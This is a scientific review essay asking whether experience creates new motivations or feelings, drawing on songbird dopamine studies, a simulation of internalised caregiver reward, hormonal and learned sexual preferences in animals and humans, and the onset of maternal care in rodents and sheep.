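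In *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine neurons that connect to the part of the brain involved in learning song. While adult finches sang, the experimenters played sounds that made some syllables seem to have gone wrong. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a distortion the birds had come to expect did not occur.

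This looks like the reward prediction error that monkeys' neurons show for juice, except that the reward is good singing. Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes a further test, in which the team distorted one syllable half the time and another only a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second. A clean version of the first then exceeds the expectation by 0.5, and a clean version of the second by only 0.2. The neurons responded more strongly to the clean version of the first. The birds were therefore comparing their singing both with the song they had learned and with how well they had been singing lately.

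The dopamine signal also changes what birds sing. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) cite experiments in which researchers activated these dopamine connections whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. According to the review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, young finches copy their tutors poorly if they lose dopamine in this part of the brain while learning.

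In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) analysed recordings of about 7,000 song phrases from five young finches. Early on, dopamine tended to peak near the end of the phrase, and as the song matured, the peak moved towards the beginning. The same shift happens when an animal learns that a signal predicts food. Finishing the phrase well may therefore act as a reward that gives value to the notes leading up to it, which is what the second test requires. Xiao and Roberts caution that the recordings do not prove the birds learn this way.

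An adult finch also goes on singing his learned song after he has left his tutor, but the song seems to need continuing support. Xiao and Roberts used light to suppress dopamine for a tenth of a second at a time while adult birds sang. The songs of seven out of ten birds deteriorated when the suppression came near the beginning or end of the phrase, compared with one out of seven when it came in the middle. The damage often grew worse after the treatment had stopped, and some birds eventually lost nearly every syllable they had learned. Their singing had depended on a signal inside the brain, although to an observer it might have looked like a habit that needed no reward.

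How could a bird acquire a standard in the first place? Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, built computer models of a brain circuit that hears the tutor's song repeatedly and learns to cancel it. After training, the circuit is almost quiet when it hears the right song, and more active when it hears something else. Whatever activity remains measures the error. Gong and colleagues then gave a simple learning program a reward equal to the negative of that activity:

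reward ∝ −(average activity of the circuit)

The program produced random syllables and adjusted them to increase this reward. Within 2,500 attempts, it had learned to copy the tutor's syllables. The version of the circuit that best matched recordings from real finches learned by changing its connections to and from inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells.

This differs from every case of learning in the previous section, because the tutor's song can become the standard without being followed by anything the finch already finds rewarding. A finch raised by another tutor would find a different song rewarding. He inherits a tendency to memorise a song and reduce the mismatch between it and his own. This experiment is the best candidate for showing that experience can create a new source of value.

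It is much less clear that the bird feels anything new. In *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018) tested whether the noise that counts as an error in song is unpleasant in general. They played short bursts of it whenever a finch sang a syllable at a low pitch, and all five birds raised their pitch to avoid it. But when landing on a particular perch triggered the same noise, the birds spent 86 per cent of their time on that perch and preferred it even while singing. Birds avoided a perch that triggered a flashing light, but did not change their song to avoid the light.

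If the noise felt bad to the bird as a whole, he should have avoided the noisy perch. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that singing and moving around each have their own reward signal. Fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the region they describe connect to the song system, and these are the ones that carry the song signal. Valence is supposed to let an animal weigh a meal against a risk, but this signal seems useful only for singing. The finch may therefore have acquired a new standard of reward but not a new pleasure.

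### When approval stops

Children also learn standards from adults, often through praise and blame. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) asked why a child keeps behaving well when nobody is there to approve. They simulated the problem with a learner whose rewards they controlled completely.

The learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square. It soon became good at finding the square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. Moving still carried a penalty but reaching the square no longer brought a reward, so the learner quickly stopped going there, which is called extinction.

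Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second network, which learned to predict how much the caregiver would reward each action. Its total reward was:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the surroundings, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the second network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. So when she left, the predicted reward replaced hers, and the learner kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

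Learners could also use the internal reward to learn. One group trained with a single obstacle and then faced grids with five, without the caregiver. They improved by following their internal reward, and eventually did about as well as learners that the caregiver was still rewarding. In another version, the caregiver gave the reward when a second character reached the green square, which it could do only if the learner moved a boulder out of its way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver had left.

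When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less and less often. It had learned to go round in circles, which its faulty network rewarded. A person who had picked up a parent's standards imperfectly might similarly feel satisfied by something the parent never cared about.

The internal reward passes both tests, but largely because of how Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed it. The second network learns only while the caregiver is present, so it never learns from her absence that the green square has become worthless. The simulation shows that a learned reward can stand on its own if the brain stores it this way, but not that human brains do. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also assume that the learner values approval from the start, and they add the internal reward to the others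 on the same scale. If a child's pride in tidying her room worked like this, it could be the old pleasure of being praised, now attached to tidying and no longer dependent on anyone's praise.

### How a means becomes an ultimate value

People also devote their lives to conquest, God or truth, often making great sacrifices. Rigoli proposes that they build these ultimate values out of "basic values", which are inherited and include food, pain, protection and the esteem of others. On this view, the brain selects a general aim that tends to bring basic rewards in many situations. The person then pursues that aim for its own sake, usually unaware of where it came from.

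Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who must choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. His aim determines what he does in each place. On the battlefield, for instance, a conqueror charges, while a philosopher or a lover of luxury flees. The table gives Rigoli's invented probabilities that the action will bring a basic reward, such as the admiration of the soldiers. The averages assume that Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place.

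| Aim | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If Alexander has no prior preference, he should choose conquest. He then pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that brains work this way because following one general aim is much simpler than calculating the best choice in every situation.

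This gives Allport's idea the mechanism it lacked, but the independence is only partial. If soldiers stopped admiring conquerors, the probabilities would change, and a new calculation might favour philosophy. How long Alexander would remain a conqueror depends on how often his brain repeats the calculation. Rigoli doesn't work out how people learn the probabilities, but suggests that they may be most open to changing their ultimate values in childhood and adolescence, or when they are very uncertain about them.

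In Rigoli's theory, wanting can also become more independent of inherited values than pleasure can. People pursue an ultimate value more vigorously the more clearly it beats the alternatives, but their mood depends on how much basic reward it actually brings. A believer who thinks the purpose of life is to suffer for her sins may feel miserable yet pursue that aim with great energy, because she expects any other life to end in hell. Experience has given her a new purpose, but how good or bad she feels still depends on the inherited values.

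The model could only give this result, because it assumes that basic values are inherited and represents each one as either reward or punishment. Rigoli acknowledges that a better version would distinguish between different kinds of basic value. The current model shows how people with the same inherited feelings could come to live for very different things, but it cannot show whether any of them also feel something new.

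## Does puberty create a feeling or switch one on?

In the cases so far, learning changed what an animal or person valued. Sexual motivation depends much more on the state of the body. Young mammals largely lack it, adults have it, and hormones account for much of the difference. That makes it the clearest candidate for a feeling that matures late. Panksepp included it, as LUST, among the emotional systems that mammals inherit. But adults differ widely in what they find attractive, so experience may also shape either the feeling itself or only what triggers it.

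### How hormones build and activate sexual behaviour

An adult animal that has lost its ovaries or testes usually mates less or stops. Injecting the missing hormones restores the behaviour, which fades again when the injections stop. Experimenters knew by the 1950s that the hormones' effect was temporary and reversible, according to *Steinach and Young, Discoverers of the Effects of Estrogen*, a history of the research.

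In 1959, Charles Phoenix and colleagues reported that hormones also have a more lasting effect early in life. They injected pregnant guinea pigs with testosterone and watched how the daughters mated as adults. According to *Sex Differences in the Development of the Rodent Corticolimbic System*, the daughters showed sexual behaviour typical of males, whereas females that first received testosterone as adults did not. Phoenix and colleagues proposed that hormones permanently organise the brain early in development, and in adulthood activate whatever behaviour that brain can produce.

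Later experiments suggest that the machinery for sexual motivation is still developing in juveniles. On this theory, it would be complete soon after birth, and puberty would only have to switch it on. *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents* notes that doses of testosterone that make adult males mate do not make juveniles mate. The juveniles' brains must therefore still be changing. Hormones cause part of that change, since the usual increase in sensitivity to testosterone is smaller in males castrated before puberty.

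*Pubertal Testosterone Programs Adult Behavioral Adaptations to Sexual Experience* separates the two effects of testosterone in an experiment with 109 male hamsters. The experimenters castrated some before puberty, at 28 days old, and others as adults, at 56 days old. Four weeks after castration, when both groups were adults, they gave these hamsters testosterone implants. Both groups then had the same hormone treatment, but only those castrated as adults had gone through puberty with testosterone. This difference affected how sexual experience changed their adult behaviour. Testosterone at puberty therefore seems to prepare an animal to learn from sexual encounters as well as to seek them. *The organizing actions of adolescent gonadal steroid hormones* suggests that, at least for male sexual behaviour, adolescence and the time around birth are parts of one long sensitive period.

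Puberty therefore completes the mechanism for sexual motivation and supplies the hormones that make it work. Neither process is learning in Carruthers's sense, because neither extracts information from what the animal senses. Sexual motivation still fits the definition of a late-maturing state, but calling it dormant is misleading, because the mechanism is not complete before puberty.

### Testosterone treatment in men

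The animal experiments measured mating, not feeling, but adults who start hormone treatment can say whether their feelings change. The best evidence comes from trials that compare testosterone with a placebo.

In the T-Trials, researchers randomly assigned 790 men aged 65 and over, all with low testosterone, to use a testosterone gel or a placebo gel for a year. *Approach to the Patient*, a guide for doctors, reports that testosterone improved 10 of 12 measures of sexual activity, including desire. The largest effect was a modest 0.45 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average treated man above about two thirds of the men on placebo. Among men who had reported low desire and had a willing partner, sexual activity increased for the first nine months, but the gain had declined by the twelfth. *Testosterone Therapy for Men With Age-Related Low Testosterone* (Basaria,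 2021) reports that the men's vitality and physical function did not improve, so the hormone seems to have acted on sexual motivation in particular rather than just giving the men more energy.

*Testosterone Treatment and Sexual Function in Men* analyses a trial of testosterone for diabetes in which the effect lasted longer. Over two years, testosterone raised sexual desire by 0.68 points out of 10 compared with placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.86), and satisfaction with orgasm by 0.87 points. Desire is a form of wanting, while satisfaction is closer to pleasure, so testosterone may affect both. But the men's erections also improved, which may be why they were more satisfied.

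Expectation can produce similar results. A man who believes that a gel will restore his desire may report more desire even if the gel contains no hormone. *Treatment of Men for "Low Testosterone"* describes a trial in which men with erectile dysfunction improved whether they received testosterone or a placebo, with no overall advantage for testosterone. Expectation may explain this, although the men had also started taking an erection drug four weeks before the comparison began. A placebo group lets researchers subtract the effect of expectation only if the men cannot tell which treatment they are getting, and some may guess from changes in their bodies.

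Nearly all of these men had presumably felt sexual desire when they were younger, so treatment made an old feeling stronger again. Adults with a rare hormone deficiency who had never gone through puberty would be more informative, since they could describe their feelings before and after their first treatment.

### Emotion during gender-affirming treatment

Gender-affirming hormone treatment gives adults a balance of sex hormones they have not had before. If such hormones created new emotions, these adults would be well placed to notice.

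*Positive and Negative Affect Changes during Gender-Affirming Hormonal Treatment* followed 451 trans women and 422 trans men for three years from the start of treatment. Participants rated their positive and negative emotions at each visit. Positive emotion declined in both groups over the first three months, and again in trans men at 18 months. Negative emotion fell in trans men during the first year and did not change in trans women. By the end of the third year, neither kind of emotion differed from its starting level in either group.

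Smaller studies found changes that such ratings could miss. *A systematic review of psychosocial functioning changes after gender-affirming hormone therapy* reports that, in some of them, people on feminising hormones became more emotionally expressive, felt emotions more intensely and had less difficulty identifying their feelings. Some small, older studies found that people became more prone to anger within three months of starting hormones, but the best study found no difference. The review also found fairly consistent evidence that treatment reduced distress and depressive symptoms.

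It is hard to tell how much of this the hormones caused. The three-year study had no control group, and the participants knew what they were taking. Many people want this treatment for years before starting it, so they may feel relieved or hopeful whatever the hormones do to their brains. Their appearance also changes, and other people may treat them differently.

The studies also weren't designed to detect new kinds of feeling. On rating scales, people rate how strongly they feel emotions that the researchers have already named, so an unfamiliar emotion would not be on the list. Even if someone reported an unfamiliar emotion, it might not be new. She may have had it for years and noticed it only after getting better at identifying her feelings.

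### What rats learn from sexual reward

Hormones can make an animal ready to mate without determining everything that attracts it. In *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference*, Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus (2022) review experiments, many from Pfaus's laboratory, on how experience affects what attracts an animal.

In one early experiment, male rats mated and then spent half an hour in a part of a box they had previously avoided. They later spent more time there, and so did rats that had received morphine instead of mating. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, prevented this change in the rats that mated, but a drug that blocks dopamine did not. Sexual reward therefore seems to depend on opioids, which also contribute to the liking of sweet tastes. Dopamine may still matter. *The role of orgasm in the development and shaping of partner preferences*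 (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which a different dopamine-blocking drug did prevent the preference. It also cites evidence that naloxone reduces the pleasure people feel at orgasm, which makes it more likely that the rats were learning from pleasure.

Rats can attach this reward to almost any feature of a partner. Tod Kippin and colleagues let males mate with females that smelled of almond. When the males could later choose between a scented and an unscented female, both receptive, they ejaculated more often with the scented one. Males that had met the smell only on unreceptive females preferred the unscented one. The learning happens mainly in the minutes after ejaculation. Males came to prefer the scent even when they mated with an unscented female and experimenters replaced her with a scented one during those minutes.

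Quintana and colleagues report that male rats even came to prefer females scented with cadaverine, a chemical from rotting flesh that rats normally avoid. *Who, what, where, when (and maybe even why)* (2012), an earlier review of this research, describes both sexes preferring partners with noxious odours. Sexual reward can therefore override an inherited aversion, at least when rats choose a partner. The rats may have come to enjoy the smell itself, or they may only have learned that it meant a rewarding partner was near.

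Other rewards can have the same effect. *Rapid olfactory discrimination learning in adult zebrafish* reports that fish learned to approach cysteine, an odour that normally repels them, after only twelve pairings with food. Learning can also work in the opposite direction. Male mice find the scent of females rewarding without any learning. Beny (2016), in *Conditioned odor aversion induces social anxiety towards females*, trained male mice to associate this scent with something unpleasant, and they later froze or fled when they met receptive females.

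### Does the first encounter fix later preferences?

Pfaus and colleagues argue that an animal forms lasting preferences during a critical period around its first sexual rewards. *The Role of Brain Opioid Transmission in the Conditioned Ejaculatory Preference* (Quintana Zunino, 2018) tested this in 92 male rats. Some had one early encounter with an unscented female, followed by ten with almond-scented females. Others had the reverse. Control rats met only one type of female.

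A single early encounter with an unscented female prevented male rats from developing a preference for almond, even after ten later encounters with almond-scented females. This resembles Kamin's blocking effect. But a single early encounter with a scented female did not produce a lasting preference for almond. After ten later encounters with unscented females, these rats preferred unscented ones, averaging 1.94 ejaculations with the unscented female and 1.0 with the scented one. After five early encounters of either type, the rats showed no preference.

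If the first encounter always fixed a rat's preferences, both types of female should have had this effect. Quintana Zunino suggests that the natural smell of a receptive female has an inherited advantage over almond. The preference for almond was also weak in the control rats that had met only scented females, so there was little preference for a single encounter with an unscented female to prevent. Coria-Avila and colleagues add that such preferences may not last long in rats, whereas prairie voles, which form pairs, can keep theirs for life.

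Early experience has a clearer effect on whether an animal wants to mate at all. Female rats that received naloxone during their first sexual encounters later showed little interest in males, even without the drug and with all the hormones needed for mating. Hormones were not enough to sustain their desire when mating had not been rewarding. The females may have lacked a feeling that only reward could create, but a simpler explanation is that they had learned that mating brought little pleasure.

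### What matures and what is learned

Some sexual attractions don't have to be learned. *Attractive properties of sexual pheromones in mice* (2002) reports that female mice that had never encountered the scent of an adult male were still attracted to some substances in males' bedding. *Neural and Hormonal Basis of Opposite-Sex Preference by Chemosensory Signals* notes that inexperienced male mice and hamsters prefer the smell of receptive females, but inexperienced male rats did not in early studies. If the finding in rats is right, the inherited advantage that Quintana Zunino suggests may itself depend on experience.

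Animals can also learn what attracts them before they are able to mate. Quintana and colleagues describe an experiment by Keith Kendrick and colleagues in which sheep raised newborn goats and goats raised newborn sheep. The young animals also had contact with their own species, but as adults they preferred to mate with their foster mother's species. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in males. Since the preference was already there when their sexual motivation matured, it must have formed through the rewards of early care or through familiarity alone.

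Learned and unlearned attractions also differ in the brain. Kippin, Cain and Pfaus (2003) found that the smell of a receptive female and a smell that a male rat has learned to find attractive, such as almond, take different routes through his brain (*Estrous odors and sexually conditioned neutral odors activate separate neural pathways*). Experience may have created a separate sexual feeling for almond, or the two smells may reach the same feeling by different routes, as the sight of a cake and the word "cake" can both make someone hungry.

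Animals can even keep responding to a learned object after the original reward stops. Experimenters trained male quail to copulate with a terry-cloth object by presenting it before giving them access to a live female. When the females stopped coming, the quail kept copulating with the object, although a light that had signalled females lost its effect. Contact with the cloth may have been rewarding in itself, whereas the light offered nothing once it stopped predicting a female. The quail's persistence therefore may not show the independence from original rewards that Allport claimed for human motives.

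### Is a new kind of pleasure needed?

The rat experiments come close to the decisive test for a new kind of feeling, which is to compare individuals with the same bodily changes but different experiences. Depending on their training, rats with similar hormones came to prefer partners that smelled of almond, belonged to a particular strain or wore a small jacket. In each case, naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, could prevent the preference from forming. Training changed which partners the rats preferred, but the reward still depended on opioids.

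Morphine can also take the place of sexual reward in teaching rats which partners to prefer. The 2012 review reports that male rats came to prefer scented females if they received morphine when they first met one. This fits the view that all pleasures share one pleasantness, but doesn't prove it, because the pleasures of morphine and sex could feel different and still teach a rat equally well which partner to choose.

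If sexual pleasure has a pleasantness of its own, the evidence suggests that animals inherit it, so it would be one of the fixed basic feelings. Experience affects how strong the pleasure is. Coria-Avila and colleagues report that copulation without ejaculation is mildly rewarding to male rats that have never ejaculated, but apparently not to those that have. The lesser reward seems to lose its appeal once a rat has experienced the greater one, which is a change in the strength of the pleasure and doesn't require a new kind.

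## What turns an animal's aversion to infants into attraction?

Puberty makes a female rat ready to mate, but adult females that have never given birth, which researchers call virgins, usually avoid pups at first. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, which reviews decades of work on rodents, reports the same avoidance in males and recently weaned rats. One possible reason is that a strange pup may be unrelated to them. Once a female has given birth, she carries stray pups back to the nest, licks them and crouches over them to nurse.

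Mice vary more than rats in how they respond to pups. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that virgin female laboratory mice often care for pups spontaneously, while virgin males typically attack them. But in some experiments virgin females avoid pups, as rats do.

Animals cannot tell us whether pups give them a pleasure they never had before, but experimenters can test the effects of hormones and experience separately. They can give an animal the hormones of motherhood without any experience of pups, or let an animal that has not been pregnant spend time with pups.

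### How hard mothers work for pups

In one test, each press of a lever sends a pup down a chute into a rat's box. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* describes mothers as insatiable in such tests. Jamieson and Kohl report that mothers can press more often for pups than for cocaine.

The experiments from Joan Morrell's laboratory that compared pups with cocaine measured where mothers chose to spend their time, and did not use a lever. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli in New Mother Rats* describes how a mother learns over four days to associate one compartment with pups and another with cocaine, and then chooses between them.

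In the first of these comparisons, Mattson (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, offered mothers either three pups or an injection of 10 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. Eight days after giving birth, mothers preferred the compartment they associated with pups, but on days 10 and 16 they preferred the one associated with cocaine. Wansaw, Pereira and Morrell (2008), in *Characterization of maternal motivation in the lactating rat*, attribute the early preference for pups only to the larger group of mothers. Seip and Morrell (2007), in *Increasing the incentive salience of cocaine*, add that a strong preference for pups occurs almost exclusively in this early period. Cocaine remains highly attractive to mothers throughout the weeks after birth, so pups probably become less attractive.

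Jamieson and Kohl take the comparison with cocaine as evidence that pups are exceptionally pleasant. But pressing a lever and returning to a compartment measure how much a mother wants pups, not how much she enjoys them. The two can differ, since rats with a stimulated dopamine system pursue more food without liking it more.

### Amniotic fluid in sheep

In sheep, part of the reversal takes about a day and involves a single smell, that of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a lamb in the womb and still covers it at birth. Lévy, Poindron and Le Neindre (1983) tested how ewes react to the fluid in *Attraction and repulsion by amniotic fluids and their olfactory control in the ewe around parturition*, and Keller and Lévy (2012) describe the test in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system*. The ewes chose between two troughs of food, one of which also contained amniotic fluid. No lamb was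 present, so their choice showed how they reacted to the fluid itself. Ewes avoided the fluid throughout pregnancy but were strongly attracted to it around the time of birth. Ewes that had lost their sense of smell neither avoided it nor clearly sought it.

*Behaviour of ewes at parturition toward amniotic fluids from sheep, cows and goats* confirmed the reversal in ewes tested from 24 hours before birth until four hours afterwards, and the attraction lasted for at least those four hours. Nine of the ewes could also choose between plain food and food with amniotic fluid from cows. They never ate the food with cow fluid, even after giving birth, so giving birth does not simply make a ewe hungrier or less fussy.

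The attraction draws a ewe to her newborn. Keller and Lévy report that washing the fluid off lambs often disrupts mothering, especially by inexperienced ewes. This suggests that a ewe can find the fluid attractive without having raised a lamb before. As with the rats that craved brine when short of salt, a change in the body makes the animal attracted to something that used to repel it.

Amniotic fluid may also smell different to a ewe after she gives birth. Keller and Lévy describe recordings from nerve cells in the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. During pregnancy, none of the cells responded to the smell of lambs or amniotic fluid, though they did respond to food. After birth, many more responded to the smell of lambs. Pregnant ewes must be able to smell amniotic fluid, since they avoid it, so the recordings probably missed some of the relevant cells. But if the smell does change,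 the ewe could be feeling a familiar kind of pleasure in response to a new sensation.

Learning then narrows the attraction to one lamb. Within a few hours of giving birth, a ewe bonds with her own lamb and rejects others. If experimenters numb parts of her amygdala during the first eight hours, she does not learn to tell her lamb from a stranger and lets both suckle. So a ewe can accept lambs without learning to prefer her own.

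### How the hormones act

Something in a mother's blood can start the change in another animal. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) cites older experiments in which virgin females began to retrieve pups after receiving blood plasma from nursing mothers.

Jamieson and Kohl describe how several hormones act in turn on the medial preoptic area, a region in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. During pregnancy, progesterone and oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, rise sharply. In mice, progesterone causes certain cells in this region to grow new connections, while oestradiol makes them quieter at rest but easier to excite. The cells then respond more strongly and selectively to pups. If experimenters delete the receptor for either hormone from these cells, pregnancy no longer increases parental behaviour.

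The order of the hormones matters as well as the amounts. Oestradiol makes female rats without ovaries start retrieving pups sooner, but progesterone alone does not. Giving the rats progesterone for four to ten days beforehand makes them respond to lower doses of oestradiol. In mice, oestradiol works quickly if it comes within hours of a fall in progesterone, whereas longer exposure after that fall impairs retrieval and nest building.

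Prolactin, best known for its role in making milk, acts on the same region. Female mice without prolactin receptors there do not care for their pups, although they still produce milk. Oxytocin, which helps the womb contract during birth, matters most for starting maternal care. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor take longer to begin caring for pups, but then show only subtle problems.

Damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without generally impairing movement or perception. Electrically stimulating the area, or applying oestradiol or prolactin to it, can produce maternal behaviour in virgin females and in males. The brains of these animals must therefore already contain much of the machinery for care.

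Jamieson and Kohl describe a long-standing model in which the medial preoptic area makes pups rewarding by activating dopamine neurons. These neurons connect to the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and their activity makes a mother want to approach her pups. Consistent with this, mothers that have lost dopamine respond less to pups and retrieve them poorly. But in one experiment, mother rats with damaged dopamine pathways still nursed their pups and built nests. As with sugar, dopamine seems to matter more for pursuing the reward than for what the animal does once it has it.

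The role of opioids is unclear. Jamieson and Kohl report that morphine suppresses maternal behaviour in rats, while blocking opioid receptors increases nursing. We might expect opioids to make pups more attractive instead, because they contribute to the liking of sugar and sexual reward seems to depend on them. A rat on morphine may have less need of other pleasures, and one whose opioid receptors are blocked may nurse more to make up for a weaker pleasure. Or the reward of pups may depend on opioids less than sexual reward does. We cannot distinguish these explanations by measuring only how much a mother nurses.

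### The cells that motherhood retunes

Logeman and colleagues looked for the cells that hormones change. They compared gene activity in about 60,000 cell nuclei from mothers, fathers, virgin females and virgin males. One small group of cells near the medial preoptic area stood out in mothers. When the researchers put a pup in the cage, these cells became active in mothers but not in fathers or virgins. Their activity peaked within the first minute and then subsided.

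The cells differ in mothers because prolactin switches on their gene for the oxytocin receptor. They can then respond to the oxytocin that a mother's brain releases when she meets a pup. In brain slices, a drug that mimics oxytocin strongly excited these cells in tissue from mothers but had no effect on them in tissue from virgins.

Logeman and colleagues also gave virgin females an always-active prolactin receptor in these cells. The virgins retrieved pups sooner and spent more time crouching over them. Deleting either the prolactin or the oxytocin receptor from this part of the brain made mothers slower to retrieve pups, but they groomed, crouched and built nests as usual. Silencing the cells in mothers had no notable effect, so mothers must have other ways of producing the same behaviour.

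These cells activate a second group in the medial preoptic area, which acts as a hub for parental care. When experimenters stimulated the first group with no pup present, the share of active hub cells rose from 8 to 48 per cent in mothers and from 13 to 46 per cent in virgins. Virgins therefore already have the hub and a working connection to it. Motherhood adds a new trigger to this existing circuit by making the first group sensitive to oxytocin.

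### Learning to care without giving birth

Virgins can also come to care for pups by spending time with them. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area in response to pup predicting cues in maternal rats* cites findings that virgin rats typically need six to eight days of constant exposure, although some take only two and others eleven. Jamieson and Kohl add that exposure works even in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so the change does not require the hormones these organs produce. In the rat study, however, virgins that had lived with pups since the pups' birth still showed no maternal behaviour after eight or nine days.

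Mice can change much faster. Bair-Marshall, Cassel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit plasticity transforms infant neglect into maternal care*, put virgin female mice in a box with pups at one end and an unfamiliar object at the other. Scores ranged from −1 for a mouse that spent all its time on the object's side to +1 for one that spent it all on the pups' side. Eleven virgins then lived with a mother and her litter for two to three hours a day, while ten others lived with an adult female without pups. The table shows their average scores.

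| Company | Before | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and pups | −0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Adult female only | −0.27 | −0.17 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

A score of −0.24 means that, of the time the mice spent on either side, about 38 per cent was with the pups. After one session with a mother and her litter, this share rose to about 68 per cent. By the fourth day, these virgin mice retrieved pups in 75 per cent of trials, up from none at the start. A separate group of virgins that lived with a mother and pups did not become more attracted to unfamiliar adults, so the experience had not simply made them more sociable.

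Bair-Marshall and colleagues traced the initial avoidance to a pathway from the central amygdala to the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that controls arousal. This pathway became very active when inexperienced virgins met a pup. The stronger the response, the longer the animals waited before approaching again. After they had lived with pups, the response was about a quarter as strong.

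This change depended on oxytocin. Virgins without oxytocin receptors in the central amygdala did not come to prefer pups. In another experiment, blocking these receptors before each session with the mother and litter prevented virgins from spending more time with pups later, but blocking them just before the test did not. Oxytocin therefore helped the mice learn from the experience, but they did not need it each time they approached a pup.

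The virgins also quickly get better at caring for pups. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, Glat, Gundacker and colleagues (2022) timed how long females took to return all the pups to the nest. On the first day, virgins took 402 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for mothers and 57 for foster mothers. The virgins took 168 seconds on the second day and 73 on the third, when they were no longer significantly slower than the other two groups. Three weeks later, they took only 98 seconds on their first attempt.

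Even when virgins behave like mothers, their brains may work differently. Glat and colleagues found that a circuit linking the anterior cingulate cortex with the thalamus helped virgins learn to care for pups. Increasing or reducing activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed how readily virgins showed maternal behaviour, but not how readily foster mothers did.

### Was the attraction there all along?

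Experience may make pups attractive, or it may remove an aversion that was hiding an existing attraction. To test this, Bair-Marshall and colleagues silenced the amygdala pathway in virgins that had never met pups. These mice had an average preference score of 0.58, compared with 0.19 for untreated virgins. In a smaller comparison, they preferred being near pups about as much as experienced females did. They therefore did not need to learn this preference by living with pups.

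The untreated virgins in this experiment did not avoid pups on average, so silencing the pathway strengthened a mild preference rather than reversing an aversion. The mice may also have approached out of curiosity once pups no longer alarmed them. Preferring pups to an object does not show that a mouse enjoys them as a mother might.

Other findings suggest that adults have a hidden capacity for care. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but Jamieson and Kohl report that the males care for pups if experimenters remove the vomeronasal organ, which detects certain chemical signals. When Logeman and colleagues deleted the receptor for male hormones from cells in the medial preoptic area of adult virgin males, the mice stopped attacking pups and spent more time grooming them.

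Animals can start caring for infants long before they become parents. Jamieson and Kohl describe recent work in which young mice abruptly began caring for younger siblings at about two weeks old. The change did not depend on social experience or ovarian hormones. At the same age, immune cells in the brain were pruning connections to the cells that control parenting. Puberty later changes how the two sexes respond to infants, making males more likely to attack. In mice, then, motherhood makes a tendency that appeared early in life stronger and more consistent.

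### Caring without attraction

Mothers and experienced virgins may behave alike towards pups but want them for different reasons. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (McRae, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the high-pitched calls that mouse pups make when away from the nest. The study compared mothers, inexperienced virgins, and virgins that had lived with a mother and litter for three to six days. The mothers and experienced virgins were equally good at retrieving pups.

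Each mouse then spent two minutes exploring a Y-shaped box, where one speaker played recorded pup calls and another played white noise. The box contained no pups and no pup smell. Mothers spent more time investigating the calls than the noise, but neither group of virgins showed a preference. McRae and colleagues suggest that mothers and experienced virgins may have different motives for retrieving pups. Alternatively, experienced virgins may need to smell a pup as well as hear it.

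The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. Only the mothers' preference was statistically significant, but a direct comparison of the three groups found no significant difference (p = 0.27). When the test lasted ten minutes, none of the groups had a lasting preference. Even if the difference is real, it could come from the amount of experience rather than from pregnancy or birth, because the mothers had raised two litters while the experienced virgins had spent less than a week with pups.

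Lever-pressing experiments give further reason to distinguish caring for pups from being attracted to them. *Wired for motherhood* describes work by Hauser and Gandelman in which nursing mice pressed a lever for pups at a much higher rate than virgins did. In the paper's main experiment, both mothers and virgins cared for pups, but the virgins often hesitated on the first day, while the mothers picked up a pup as soon as they had sniffed it. Virgins can therefore do much of what mothers do while apparently wanting pups less.

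In one experiment, damage to the nucleus accumbens made mother rats worse at caring for pups in the home cage but did not reduce how often they pressed a lever to get pups. Poor care therefore doesn't prove that a mother has lost interest in her pups.

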